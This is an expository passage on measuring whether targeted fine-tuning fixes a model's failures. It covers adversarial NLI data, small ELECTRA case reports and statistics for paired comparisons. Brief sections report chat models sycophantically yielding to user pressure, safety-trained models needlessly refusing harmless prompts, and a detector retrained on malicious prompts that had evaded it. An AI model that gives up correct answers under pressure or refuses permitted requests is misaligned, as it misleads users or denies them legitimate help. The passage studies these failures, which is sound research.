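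Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They collected NLI hypotheses for ten paragraphs over 20 rounds, with 550 hypotheses per round in each of three conditions. In the first condition, writers had no model to fool. In the second, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and in the third, they tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. For the final test, the researchers and five outside experts wrote about 1,000 hypotheses on the same paragraphs without using a model.

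After four rounds, the ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. After 20, the model trained against an updated opponent was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial data also helped a different model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with it and 83.1% with ordinary data. Adversarial hypotheses cost about twice as much to collect, but a few of them were still better value for money than many ordinary ones.

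The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of writing | 1 | 20 |
| Passages in the training data | About 3,400 for BERT | 10 |
| Training items per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Main test | 12 outside datasets | New hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs |
| Adversarial compared with ordinary data | Worse on most datasets | 26% fewer errors |

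The most likely explanation is coverage, since a few hard and varied examples may be difficult to learn from, but hundreds of them about one paragraph can cover most of what anyone might ask about it. Wallace and colleagues found that their adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and that their labels were harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. Neither study varied the number of rounds and the number of passages separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

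The two studies' results are also closer than their headline findings suggest. Wallace and colleagues found no early advantage for adversarial data, which is consistent with the other study's single round. They also found no advantage outside their ten paragraphs. On MultiNLI and on HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut, the models from all three conditions scored about the same as the model they had started from. Hypotheses that shared most of their words with the passage were entailed less often in the adversarial data than in the ordinary data (47.3% against 54.2%), so the adversarial data gave the shortcut less support. Even so, 20 rounds of it did not noticeably improve the models' performance on HANS.

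### Language models in place of the writers

BERT and RoBERTa are several generations old, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. Newer projects tend to replace the human writers with language models, which makes many rounds cheap to run. *LoopTool* (2025), for example, describes a loop for language models that call software tools. After each round, a generator turns every verified failure into several new examples that keep a similar structure but change the scenario.

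In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have a language model write NLI items. They keep the items that a small version of RoBERTa misclassifies, provided that three other models all agree with the intended label. They automatically sort the failures into clusters, such as negation or numerical errors, and train a selection policy to choose which clusters to use for retraining. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0 to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7 to 72.0% on MultiNLI.

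These gains are totals for whole benchmarks, so they don't show which clusters improved. The policy's reward is based on validation scores after retraining, with deductions for forgetting and for the cost of the data. This reward favors picking failures whose repair raises the score most, so the policy could pass over a rare one indefinitely. Requiring three other models to agree keeps out many wrong labels, but it also discards any failure that those models share. The low starting score on MultiNLI suggests that much of the 17-point gain came from adapting to a new kind of text.

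Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, come closer to reporting results by type of failure. They used a large image-text model, Qwen3.6-27B, to find weaknesses in a 460-million-parameter model small enough for a phone. In each round, the large model wrote questions about images from sources on which the small model had often failed, graded the answers, and rewrote a catalog of the small model's weaknesses. The catalog came to include problems the researchers had not listed at the start, such as gibberish arithmetic. The small model did not change during this search, so changes in the catalog reflected only what the large model had tested. The number of entries in such a catalog would be as poor a measure of repair as the number of numerical items in ANLI.

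Hashmi and colleagues then trained six copies of the small model on different groups of weaknesses and merged them. As a matched control, they compared training on the diagnosed failures with training on the same amount of general data. The targeted data did better in all four areas of ability they tested, although an area such as document reading is broader than a single failure type. The finished model averaged 62.3 over 17 benchmarks, 7.4 points higher than the starting model.

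During the earlier stages of training, the model had become more likely to repeat itself without stopping in long answers. That average didn't reflect this new failure because the benchmarks' answers are only a few words long. Hashmi and colleagues found the problem by testing long answers separately. They corrected it with pairs of answers to the same question, one that ended normally and one that had fallen into a loop.

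## Case reports from single systems

Most targeted fixes are small projects in which one or two people fine-tune one model once or twice and compare scores. They seldom have repeated runs or a control, but they show what developers measure to judge whether a fix worked, and many include enough figures for readers to check their conclusions.

Several of the clearest examples use ELECTRA, usually the small version, which has 14 million parameters and trains quickly on one graphics card. Some are course projects from the University of Texas at Austin and shouldn't be expected to be as careful as large experiments. But they follow the usual steps closely, and their mistakes are easy to make.

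### Negation training without a negation score

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh sorted 2,089 errors that ELECTRA-small made on AddSent, the reading test with misleading sentences, and tagged 845 of them as negation confusion. They did not report how many correctly answered items would have received the same tag. If 40% of all the passages contain a word such as "not", about 40% of the errors will too, even if the model handles negation perfectly. Another of their breakdowns suggests that negation was often not to blame. In 30.6% of the errors, the model gave part of the right answer, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". (The counts themselves are uncertain. With 2,089 errors on 3,560 items, accuracy would be 41.3%, but the paper's main results put it at 54.0%.)

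About 2,900 extra training examples, generated by rule, were meant to reduce negation errors. Half add a negated aside to the passage but keep the answer, as in "The Broncos won. Some claim they didn't win." The other half negate the key statement, so the passage no longer answers the question. Examples with a negation also counted three times as much as others in the loss.

The AddSent score rose by only half a point. The test set probably had 1,780 items, because all 14 AddSent scores that the paper gives for adversarially fine-tuned models fit a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780. On that assumption, the model gained nine correct answers, while a similar method aimed at confusion between names, dates and other entities gained 26.

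Nine answers could come from anywhere in the test. The negation model also trained on about 28% more examples, and no control model trained on as many extra ordinary examples. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that their earlier adversarial fine-tuning had already taught the model to handle many negations. They could have tested this by scoring the items that contain a negation before and after each stage of fine-tuning.

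The test items probably also overlap with the training data. Jia and Liang published AddSent only as a test set, built from 1,000 SQuAD development questions with up to five misleading sentences each. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, so they seem to have split its 3,560 items in half. If they did so at random, most of the test questions were also in the training data, with the same passage and answer but a different misleading sentence.

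The same 1,000 questions are also in the development set used to measure ordinary accuracy. ELECTRA-base's score on that set rose from 85.46% to 89.97% after adversarial fine-tuning, whereas accuracy fell slightly when Jia and Liang, and later Wang and Bansal, trained on adversarial data. The repeated questions could explain about 1.4 points of the rise if the model had missed about 15% of them before fine-tuning and answered them all correctly afterward.

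The rest may have a simpler cause, which is that the model was mistakenly trained on the ordinary test questions. In one place the paper gives the number of ordinary training questions as 10,570, exactly the size of SQuAD's development set, which contains every question in the ordinary test. But ELECTRA-small's ordinary score fell from 78.16% to 62.85% after training on the same kind of mixture, which is hard to explain if it had seen the answers. The paper does not say which part of SQuAD supplied the questions, so this is only a suspicion. Splitting the data by passage instead of by item would have prevented the overlap within AddSent.

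### Working out the loss outside the slice

Noghabaei did report accuracy on the target slice, but not on the remaining items. Anyone can work out the missing figure by rearranging the identity for aggregate accuracy:

accuracy on the rest = (overall accuracy − slice share × slice accuracy) ÷ (1 − slice share)

The negation slice had 3,620 of the 10,000 validation pairs, a share of 0.362.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on negation pairs | Implied accuracy on the rest | Implied errors on the rest |
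|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 91.4% | 78.2% | 98.9% | 71 |
| With hand-written negations | 91.2% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 359 |
| With automatic negations | 91.0% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 498 |

If the reported figures are accurate, the model with the automatic negations answered 387 more negation pairs correctly but 427 fewer ordinary pairs. Noghabaei concludes that the fix did not harm overall performance, but by these figures errors on ordinary pairs would have become seven times as common.

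A mistake in the reported numbers is more likely. ELECTRA-small scored between 89 and 90% on SNLI in the other projects, so 98.9% on the pairs without a negation isn't credible. The most suspicious figure is the size of the negation slice. At the rate of negation that Hossain and colleagues found in SNLI sentences, at most about 2.4% of pairs should contain one. With a slice of that size, the same accuracies would imply that the fix corrected about 26 negation pairs while accuracy on the rest fell from 91.7 to 91.1%.

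Noghabaei's filter may have been too broad. A search for the letters "not" would also find "another", which is common in captions, though probably not common enough to account for 36% of the pairs. The hand-written examples may also be a source of error, because Noghabaei added them to both the training data and the validation set.

The results by label also suggest that the slice changed between models. Accuracy was higher with automatic negations in the training data than with hand-written ones, by 2.5 points on entailments, 1.8 on neutral pairs and 2.2 on contradictions, but by 3.3 points on the slice overall. That can't happen on a fixed set of items, because the overall gain is a weighted average of the three. The slice may have come to include more contradictions, which had the highest accuracy. The automatic method turns entailments into contradictions, so adding its output to the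 validation set would have that effect. Part of the gain would then come from test items that follow the same rule as the training items. A typing error could also explain the mismatch.

### A test with only one correct answer

Chris Achard's *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* includes a control, which the other small projects lack. Achard wrote 100 contradictions for training and 100 for testing, each a pair of similarly worded sentences. In one pair, the premise is "A skateboarder skates in the pool and doesn't swim", and the hypothesis is "A skate swims in the pool." The table shows ELECTRA-small's accuracy after fine-tuning on different sets. The middle test contains the SNLI contradictions whose two sentences have the most similar words.

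| Fine-tuning examples | SNLI test set | Most similar SNLI contradictions | Hand-written contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 91.2% | 62% |
| 300 ordinary examples | 89.1% | 90.6% | 62% |
| 100 hand-written contradictions | 88.4% | 93.7% | 72% |
| 100 hand-written contradictions and 200 ordinary examples of the other labels | 88.9% | 92.9% | 75% |

Training on the 300 ordinary examples left accuracy on the hand-written test at 62%, so the rise to 75% came from the content of the new examples, not from extra training alone.

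The control does not show what the model learned from them. Every item in the hand-written test is a contradiction, so a model could gain 13 points just by raising its score for that label. The middle test has the same weakness.

Achard balanced the training set to guard against such a shift, but some examples could still have had more influence than others, because training changes a model most on the examples it gets wrong. If the new training contradictions were as hard as the test ones, the model got about 38 of the 100 wrong at first, compared with perhaps 20 of the 200 ordinary examples. Most of the early corrections would then have pushed it towards "contradiction".

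The model trained only on contradictions probably had the strongest bias towards predicting "contradiction", and it reached 72%, so that bias could account for most of the gain. The model trained on the balanced set did slightly better on the hand-written test but slightly worse on the similar SNLI contradictions. A stronger bias should help on both, so the model may have learned something more from the balanced set. But the difference on the hand-written test is only three items. A set of entailed and neutral pairs with equally similar wording would have been a better test, because a model that had only become biased towards "contradiction" would do worse on it.

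Verma and Agarwal avoided this problem by reporting results for each of the three labels. They put trigger words such as "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses to mislead ELECTRA-small, then fine-tuned it on 3,000 altered and 3,000 ordinary examples.

| True label | With trigger words, before | With trigger words, after | Ordinary pairs, before | Ordinary pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 25.8% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
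| Neutral | 25.8% | 87.5% | 86.7% | 84.8% |
| Contradiction | 83.6% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 91.2% |

A shift towards one label cannot raise accuracy on all three, so this is good evidence that the model stopped being misled by these words. Its accuracy on ordinary entailments and neutral pairs fell by only one or two points.

The model could still have learned a new shortcut. The attack chose different words for each label, such as "nobody" for entailments and "cats" for neutral pairs. If the fine-tuning data paired words and labels in the same way, "nobody" would have become a sign of entailment. After fine-tuning, accuracy was slightly higher with trigger words than without them for all three labels, as would happen if the model relied on them a little. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a model that relied fully on the words would have scored close to 100%. Putting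 each word in front of hypotheses with the other labels would show whether the model had learned this shortcut, and new trigger words would test for transfer.

### Counting what the fix broke

*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) gives separate figures for fixed and broken items. Lin used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the hypothesis of each of 1,500 SNLI test pairs twice, once for each of the other two labels, which produced 3,000 new pairs.

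ELECTRA-small scored 83.2% on these pairs after training on SNLI alone and 90.6% after training on SNLI and the new pairs together. The second score is weak evidence of a repair, because the model had trained on the same pairs. On a second set of 3,000 generated pairs, which is a fairer test, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. Accuracy on the SNLI test set barely changed, from 89.0% to 89.1%, but that test was also contaminated, because the model had by then seen 1,500 of its premises in training.

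On the second set, the new training corrected the model's answers on 4.70% of the pairs (about 141) but introduced errors on 1.73% (about 52). About 29 of the pairs with new errors (56%) were neutral. For example, the model now labeled "The boys are playing with Legos" as entailing that the boys are developing their spatial reasoning skills. Lin suspects that the added examples made the model too likely to predict a definite label instead of neutral.

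Retraining alone could also have broken most of these 52 pairs. On 6.4% of all the pairs, one of Lin's two models was right and the other wrong, which is close to the 7% of labels on which McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs disagreed. But ordinary retraining should fix about as many pairs as it breaks, so it can't easily explain why 141 were fixed and only 52 broken.

We also can't conclude from the 56% that the model got worse at neutral pairs overall, because neutral pairs may have been common among the fixed items too. Contradictions made up 44% of the fixed items, so up to 79 fixed items could have been neutral. Reporting fixed and broken items for each label would have answered this. A second model trained only on SNLI would have shown how many items retraining breaks by itself.

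Petrov reports each type of error as a share of the 20 errors read at each stage, not as an error rate. Multiplying each share by the overall error rate on the challenge set (25.1% before fine-tuning and 9.3% after) gives a rough error rate for each type.

| Type of error | Share of errors, before | Share of errors, after | Implied error rate, before | Implied error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
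| Word overlap | 35% | 10% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| Negation | 20% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Length mismatch | 15% | 20% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 10% | 30% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Unknown | 25% | 30% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Length mismatches became a larger share of the errors, but their implied rate halved. The share of ambiguous pairs tripled, although the model got about as many of them wrong as before. These rates are very rough, because each of the 20 errors read before fine-tuning represents 1.3% of the challenge set, and the shares in that column add up to 105%.

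### An exam grader and a speech recognizer

Applied systems raise the same problems. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that marks short answers in medical exams. The program finds the most similar answer that a person has already graded and copies that grade if the match is close enough. The researchers simulated three ways a student who doesn't know the answer might try to fool it. They then retrained it with examples of all three, or of two while testing on the third. The table shows how often the program accepted the bogus answers.

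| Bogus answer | Before | After training on all three kinds | After training on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| A correct answer mixed with wrong ones | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training the program on one kind of bogus answer always helped against that kind. It also helped against summaries and mixed answers that the program had not trained on, but not against copied words. The program still scored about 0.98 out of 1 on real students' answers, so the improvement did not come from rejecting answers in general.

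The average depends heavily on how the bogus answers are weighted, because there were 14,657 copied-word answers and fewer than 600 of each other kind. In the test on unfamiliar kinds, the average falls from 7.9% to 6.6% if every bogus answer counts equally, which hides two large improvements. Weighting each kind equally instead gives a fall from 22.8% to 5.8% and obscures the one kind that did not improve.

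Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't explain why copied words were different. One possibility is that the program learned to associate length with wrong answers. Summaries and mixed answers tend to be longer than a real answer such as "Guillain-Barré syndrome", while a few copied words need not be. If so, the program may also reject correct answers from students who write at length. This would barely lower the score on real answers if few students write that way. Measuring accuracy on long correct answers would test this explanation.

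GPT-4, which the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, showed the opposite pattern. Tested on 100 answers of each kind, it accepted 11% of the copied-word answers, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed answers.

Adversarial retraining can also improve a classifier mostly on inputs that the retraining did not target. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector of malicious prompts on attacks that had evaded it. Its accuracy rose by up to 19.9 points on harmless prompts but by at most 6.2 points on any type of attack.

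Speech recognition provides a similar example, although it did not involve adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on examples selected because the model got them wrong. In *Error Rate Is Not Enough*, Ibaraki and Chiang (2026) trained a recognizer on four languages with less than five hours of recordings each and compared several ways of getting more out of the data. Of the methods used alone, only SpecAugment, which hides random stretches of time and frequency during training, lowered both overall error measures in all four languages. Yet in Kakabe, a tonal language of Guinea, it increased tone errors by 4%, from 488 to about 508.

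That increase is small enough to be due to chance. But Ibaraki and Chiang proposed a plausible mechanism and tested part of it. Tone depends almost entirely on pitch, so when SpecAugment hides the pitch, a model has little other information for identifying the tone. Tones are also rare in the training data, where a typical Kakabe tone appeared 81 times, compared with 2,120 times for a typical vowel.

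If rarity is part of the problem, more examples of words with tones should help. Ibaraki and Chiang made new sentences by swapping in random words from the training vocabulary, which raised the share of words with tones by 38%, and used synthetic voices to read them. Adding these recordings to SpecAugment reduced tone errors by 9% compared with SpecAugment alone, and reduced overall errors further. Another word-swapping method, which left the share of words with tones unchanged, produced 11% more tone errors when combined with SpecAugment than training with neither method.

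The results fit the explanation, but the evidence on tone comes from one language, and both differences are barely statistically significant. The second way of swapping words reduced errors on palatalization, another distinction that is rare in the training data, without making the sounds more common, and the researchers can't explain why.

### Chat models that give in too easily

Chat models often give up a correct answer when a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy. Training a model to stick to its answers could easily make it ignore users who are right.

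Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both how often models yield to pressure and how often they update on evidence. They asked four open models of three to eight billion parameters questions from four datasets. If a model answered correctly, they replied that they thought the answer was something else and asked if it was sure. The model "yields" if it then switches to a wrong answer. If its first answer was wrong, they gave it a note with supporting evidence, and the model "updates" if it then gives the right answer. Both rates are needed to show whether a model distinguishes pressure from evidence, because one that always changes its answer would do well on updating and badly on yielding, while one that never changes its answer would do the reverse.

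The researchers fine-tuned each model with direct preference optimization, using examples of resisting pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both. The table shows percentage-point changes on held-out questions for two of the models. A repair would make a model yield less to pressure without making it update less on evidence.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, pressure examples: yielding | Llama-3.1-8B, pressure examples: updating | Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds: yielding | Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds: updating | Qwen3-8B, pressure examples: yielding | Qwen3-8B, pressure examples: accuracy without pushback |
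|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 | +12.6 | −0.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 | +17.4 | +2.2 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (math problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 | +9.9 | −5.3 |

After training on pressure examples alone, Llama gave in to pressure much less on all four datasets. On EX-FEVER and AQuA it also became much less likely to accept evidence, so part of the improvement there was a general tendency to keep its answers. Its accuracy without any pushback rose on two datasets and fell on the other two. Those four changes average exactly zero, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed both the benefit and the harm.

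Training on both kinds of example worked better. Llama yielded less and updated more on three of the four datasets, the clearest success among these chat models. On AQuA, though, it yielded more often than it had before any fine-tuning. Yielding still fell by about 21 points on average across the four datasets, so the average does not show the increase on AQuA.

Qwen's results are worse. Training it not to yield to pushback made it yield more on every dataset, while its accuracy without pushback rose on two of them. On PopQA, accuracy rose by 2.2 points and yielding by 17.4. The yielding rate covers only questions that the model first answers correctly, and fine-tuning changes which questions those are. But accuracy changed so little that a few newly correct answers that the model gives up easily probably can't explain a 17-point rise.

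Ma and colleagues point out that Qwen had little room to improve, since it yielded in only about 6% of cases on PopQA and 4% on AQuA before training. They built the training examples from each model's own behavior, so Qwen may also have had fewer real mistakes to learn from.

Yielding and updating seem to rely on many of the same neurons. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. This overlap may be why training against one behavior so often weakens the other. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations directly, removing the part that the two behaviors had in common, a few settings reduced yielding and improved updating, but the gains were small.

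Overcorrection can occur without fine-tuning. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight chat models on conversations that invite flattery and on others in which the user deserves support. An instruction to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight. In seven, it also significantly increased the opposite failure, coldness towards the user. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate even without the instruction, but also the highest rate of coldness, at 26.4%.

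An update can also affect a failure largely unrelated to its target. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October version updated to respond better in emotionally sensitive conversations. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52%. Readers can see these changes because OpenAI reports them in a separate table, but they are small and may not come from the targeted training.

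Safety training can also cause the opposite error, needless refusal. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to harmless words and phrases in the harmful training prompts, which the model learns to treat as signs of danger. The researchers extracted these phrases and used them to write harmless prompts for the fine-tuning data, so that the phrases no longer predicted a refusal.

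They compared the matched prompts with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. In one setup with Llama 2, adding Alpaca sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts. The matched prompts kept these refusals much lower while still making the model safer against harmful requests. The method also needed far fewer harmless examples, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage.

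## How to report a targeted fix

Many of these case reports would have been easier to judge with a few more numbers, most of which the developers could have computed from results they already had. General guidance on reporting covers part of what was missing. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) recommend breaking results down by any feature of the test items that might affect performance (often called disaggregated evaluation). In their example, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also want developers to explain how they computed their averages and to publish the result for every test item, so that others can produce any missing breakdowns.

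Few papers meet this standard. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers from leading AI venues fully reported their results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 16.0% is approximate because, on average, two reviewers coding the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Neither figure measures how often developers report accuracy on the slice they were trying to fix.

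Official guidance has begun to cover uncertainty too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, measure its components separately and consider whether a test has enough items. The network's companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The post adds that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, since the two intervals overlap.

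Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor test of a fix, though, because the developer scores the same items before and after. Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 77 to 87 out of 100 by correcting ten answers and breaking none. The intervals overlap (68 to 84% and 79 to 92%), but if each changed answer were equally likely to improve or worsen, all ten would change in the same direction only about once in 500 times.

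### Decisions to make before training

None of this guidance deals specifically with targeted fixes, where the order of the work matters. Suppose an NLI model wrongly labels entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions when they contain a negation. A developer could test a fix in this order:

1. Define the failure and write a rule for which items belong to the target slice. Here the slice would be entailed and neutral pairs in which a negation affects the meaning, because many pairs that contain "not" would keep the same label without it. Two people should apply the rule without seeing the model's answers.
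2. Choose the smallest gain on the slice that would count as a repair, and estimate how many items it takes to detect one.
3. Hold out three groups of test items. One has the same form as the fine-tuning examples. Another has new forms, such as "nobody" or "failed to" if the fine-tuning examples all use "not". The third tempts the model into the opposite error, which here means real contradictions that contain a negation. No source sentence should appear in both the fine-tuning data and a test group.
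4. Fine-tune the model on the targeted examples, and train a matched control.
5. Repeat both with several random seeds.
6. Recheck the labels of items whose answers changed, without telling the reviewers which model gave which answer.

The developer should compare the targeted model directly with the control. Even if the targeted model improves significantly on the original and the control does not, the difference between the two may not be significant. Two models can also differ significantly from each other when neither differs significantly from the original. In Ibaraki and Chiang's speech-recognition study, neither SpecAugment nor randomly replaced words changed tone errors significantly from the baseline. Only a direct comparison showed that adding the replaced words to SpecAugment reduced tone errors (p = 0.043).

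Repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the result varies between runs. An interval computed from one model's answers covers only the choice of test items. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist instruction to state what variation error bars capture, such as the choice of test data or the model's starting values. Suppose that, over five seeds, the difference in accuracy on the slice between the targeted model and its control is 6, −2, 11, 3 and 8 points. Training with only the third seed would show an 11-point gain, but the average is 5.2 points, and an interval based on the spread between seeds runs from about −1 to +11.

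### Counting fixed and broken items

The most useful addition to a report is a count of the items the model newly gets right and newly gets wrong, both in the target slice and across the whole test set. This only requires comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the test set has 5,000 items, 200 of them in the target slice. After fine-tuning, the model gets 30 target items right that it used to get wrong, and 18 wrong that it used to get right. Across the whole test set, those counts are 350 and 200.

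For n items that are each right or wrong, these counts are enough to compute the gain and its uncertainty:

gain = (fixed − broken) ÷ n

standard error = √( fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² ÷ n ) ÷ n

95% interval = gain ± 1.96 × standard error

This is a special case of a formula that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparing two models on the same questions. On the target slice, the fine-tuned model gets a net 12 more of the 200 questions right, a gain of 6.0 points with an interval from −0.7 to +12.7. On the whole test set, it gets a net 150 more of the 5,000 right, a gain of 3.0 points with an interval from 2.1 to 3.9. Overall accuracy has clearly risen, but the repair is not established because the slice's interval includes zero, even though the gain there is twice as large.

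McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same question. It uses only the items that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, since the rest show no difference between the models. If fine-tuning made no difference to accuracy on the slice, each changed item would be as likely to be fixed as broken, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time. For the whole test set, a split at least as uneven as 350 to 200 would occur less than once in a billion times.

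A reader who saw only the two accuracies, without the counts, could not do this calculation. If accuracy on the slice rose from 48% to 54%, the reader would have to treat the scores as if they came from different items, and the interval would widen to between −3.8 and +15.8 points. Miller therefore suggests reporting paired differences and their standard errors, along with the number of questions.

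*PaperCritic* (2026) reports a real comparison with almost the same result as the invented slice. A small model trained to judge the soundness of research papers scored 5.82 F1 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 test papers, with a paired 95% interval from −0.75 to +12.62. F1 accounts for both missed problems and false alarms. The interval includes zero, so the test is too small to show that the gain would hold on other papers. The intervals for comparisons with several other models excluded zero.

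The interval estimates the gain on similar items that the developer did not test. The net gain of 12 correct answers on the 200 tested items is known exactly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that reports of benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. If a developer claims to have repaired a failure, readers will expect the improvement to hold beyond the test.

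Broken items also matter to users. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues call them negative flips and point out that users experience them as the product getting worse. For example, a malware detector with a better average may start missing a virus that it used to catch. They apply the same idea to computed attacks, counting an image as broken if no attack on it succeeded before the update but one succeeds afterward. This requires running a new attack against each model, because different changes may fool the old and new models.

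The counts also show which labels to recheck. In a task with two possible answers, both models gave the same answer on every unchanged item, so a wrong label there cannot affect the gain. To verify the gain, the developer only has to recheck the 48 changed items. If four of the 30 fixed items turn out to have wrong labels, they count as broken instead. That leaves 26 fixed and 22 broken, and the gain shrinks from 6 points to 2. Estimating accuracy itself requires checking a random sample of all the items.

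When a language model grades the answers, the developer should also check the grader. The AAIMES Network recommends having people review some of the grader's decisions, because an automated grader can make systematic mistakes. For example, fine-tuning could produce a false gain if it changes the style of the answers and the grader scores the new style higher.

### How many target items a test needs

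Power is the probability that a test will detect a real improvement of a given size. Miller's formula for sample size becomes fairly simple for items that are either right or wrong. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 × (c − g²) ÷ g²

items, where g is the true gain and c is the share of items that change between right and wrong. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. In the example, 48 of 200 target items changed, so c is 24%. Detecting a 5-point gain would then take about 750 target items.

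| Share of items that change | Items needed to detect a 5-point gain | Items needed to detect a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | about 370 | about 90 |
| 24% | about 750 | about 180 |
| 36% | about 1,120 | about 270 |

With 200 items and the same share of changes, a test has 80% power only for gains of about 9.5 points or more. If the fix's true gain were 6 points, the test would find a significant gain only about 41% of the time. The developer can estimate the share of changes before fine-tuning by training the model twice on the old data and comparing the answers. The targeted examples will probably change some more answers, so the estimate is likely to be a little low.

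A developer can also increase statistical power by asking a language model each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The benefit levels off because more answers cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. Miller advises against making the model less random just to steady the scores, because that changes the behavior being tested.

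The formulas assume that the items are independent, but challenge sets often contain several versions of one sentence or several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of those questions wrong. Miller gives an adjustment for such clusters. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Suppose the 200 target items in the example are 50 sentences in four versions each, and the changes within each group of four have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would then be about 1.6 times as large, and the interval for the 6-point gain would run from −4.7 to +16.7. Four new sentences would give the developer more information than four variations of one.

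### "Not shown repaired" and "shown unrepaired"

A statistically insignificant result does not show that a fix failed. In the example, the interval from −0.7 to +12.7 includes both no gain and a gain large enough to satisfy most developers. To conclude that a fix fell short, a developer must rule out the smallest gain that would count as a repair, so it helps to choose that figure before training. The table shows how to read the interval if the figure is 10 points.

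| 95% interval for the gain on the target slice | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +12 to +20 | Accuracy improved by at least the required amount |
| +2 to +14 | Accuracy improved, perhaps by less than required |
| −0.7 to +12.7 | Undecided: the repair is neither established nor ruled out |
| +1 to +5 | Accuracy improved, but by less than required |
| −3 to +4 | Shown unrepaired: any gain is smaller than required |
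| −10 to −2 | Accuracy fell |

Even the result in the top row would not establish a repair without good results on the other two groups of test items.

In Khan and P's attack experiments, training on commands reduced the success of new character tricks by 2.2 points relative to the control, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.3. This interval is evidence of a small protective effect, and it rules out a reduction as large as 5 points for that training run.

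A larger test can turn an inconclusive result into clear evidence that a fix worked or that it fell short. Suppose the developer tested 750 target items and found a gain of one percentage point, with 24% of the answers changing. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.5 to +4.5 points. Because that interval excludes a 5-point gain, the developer could report that the fix had failed to produce one, which is useful to know before spending more on the same kind of data.

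### Small slices, ceilings and many comparisons

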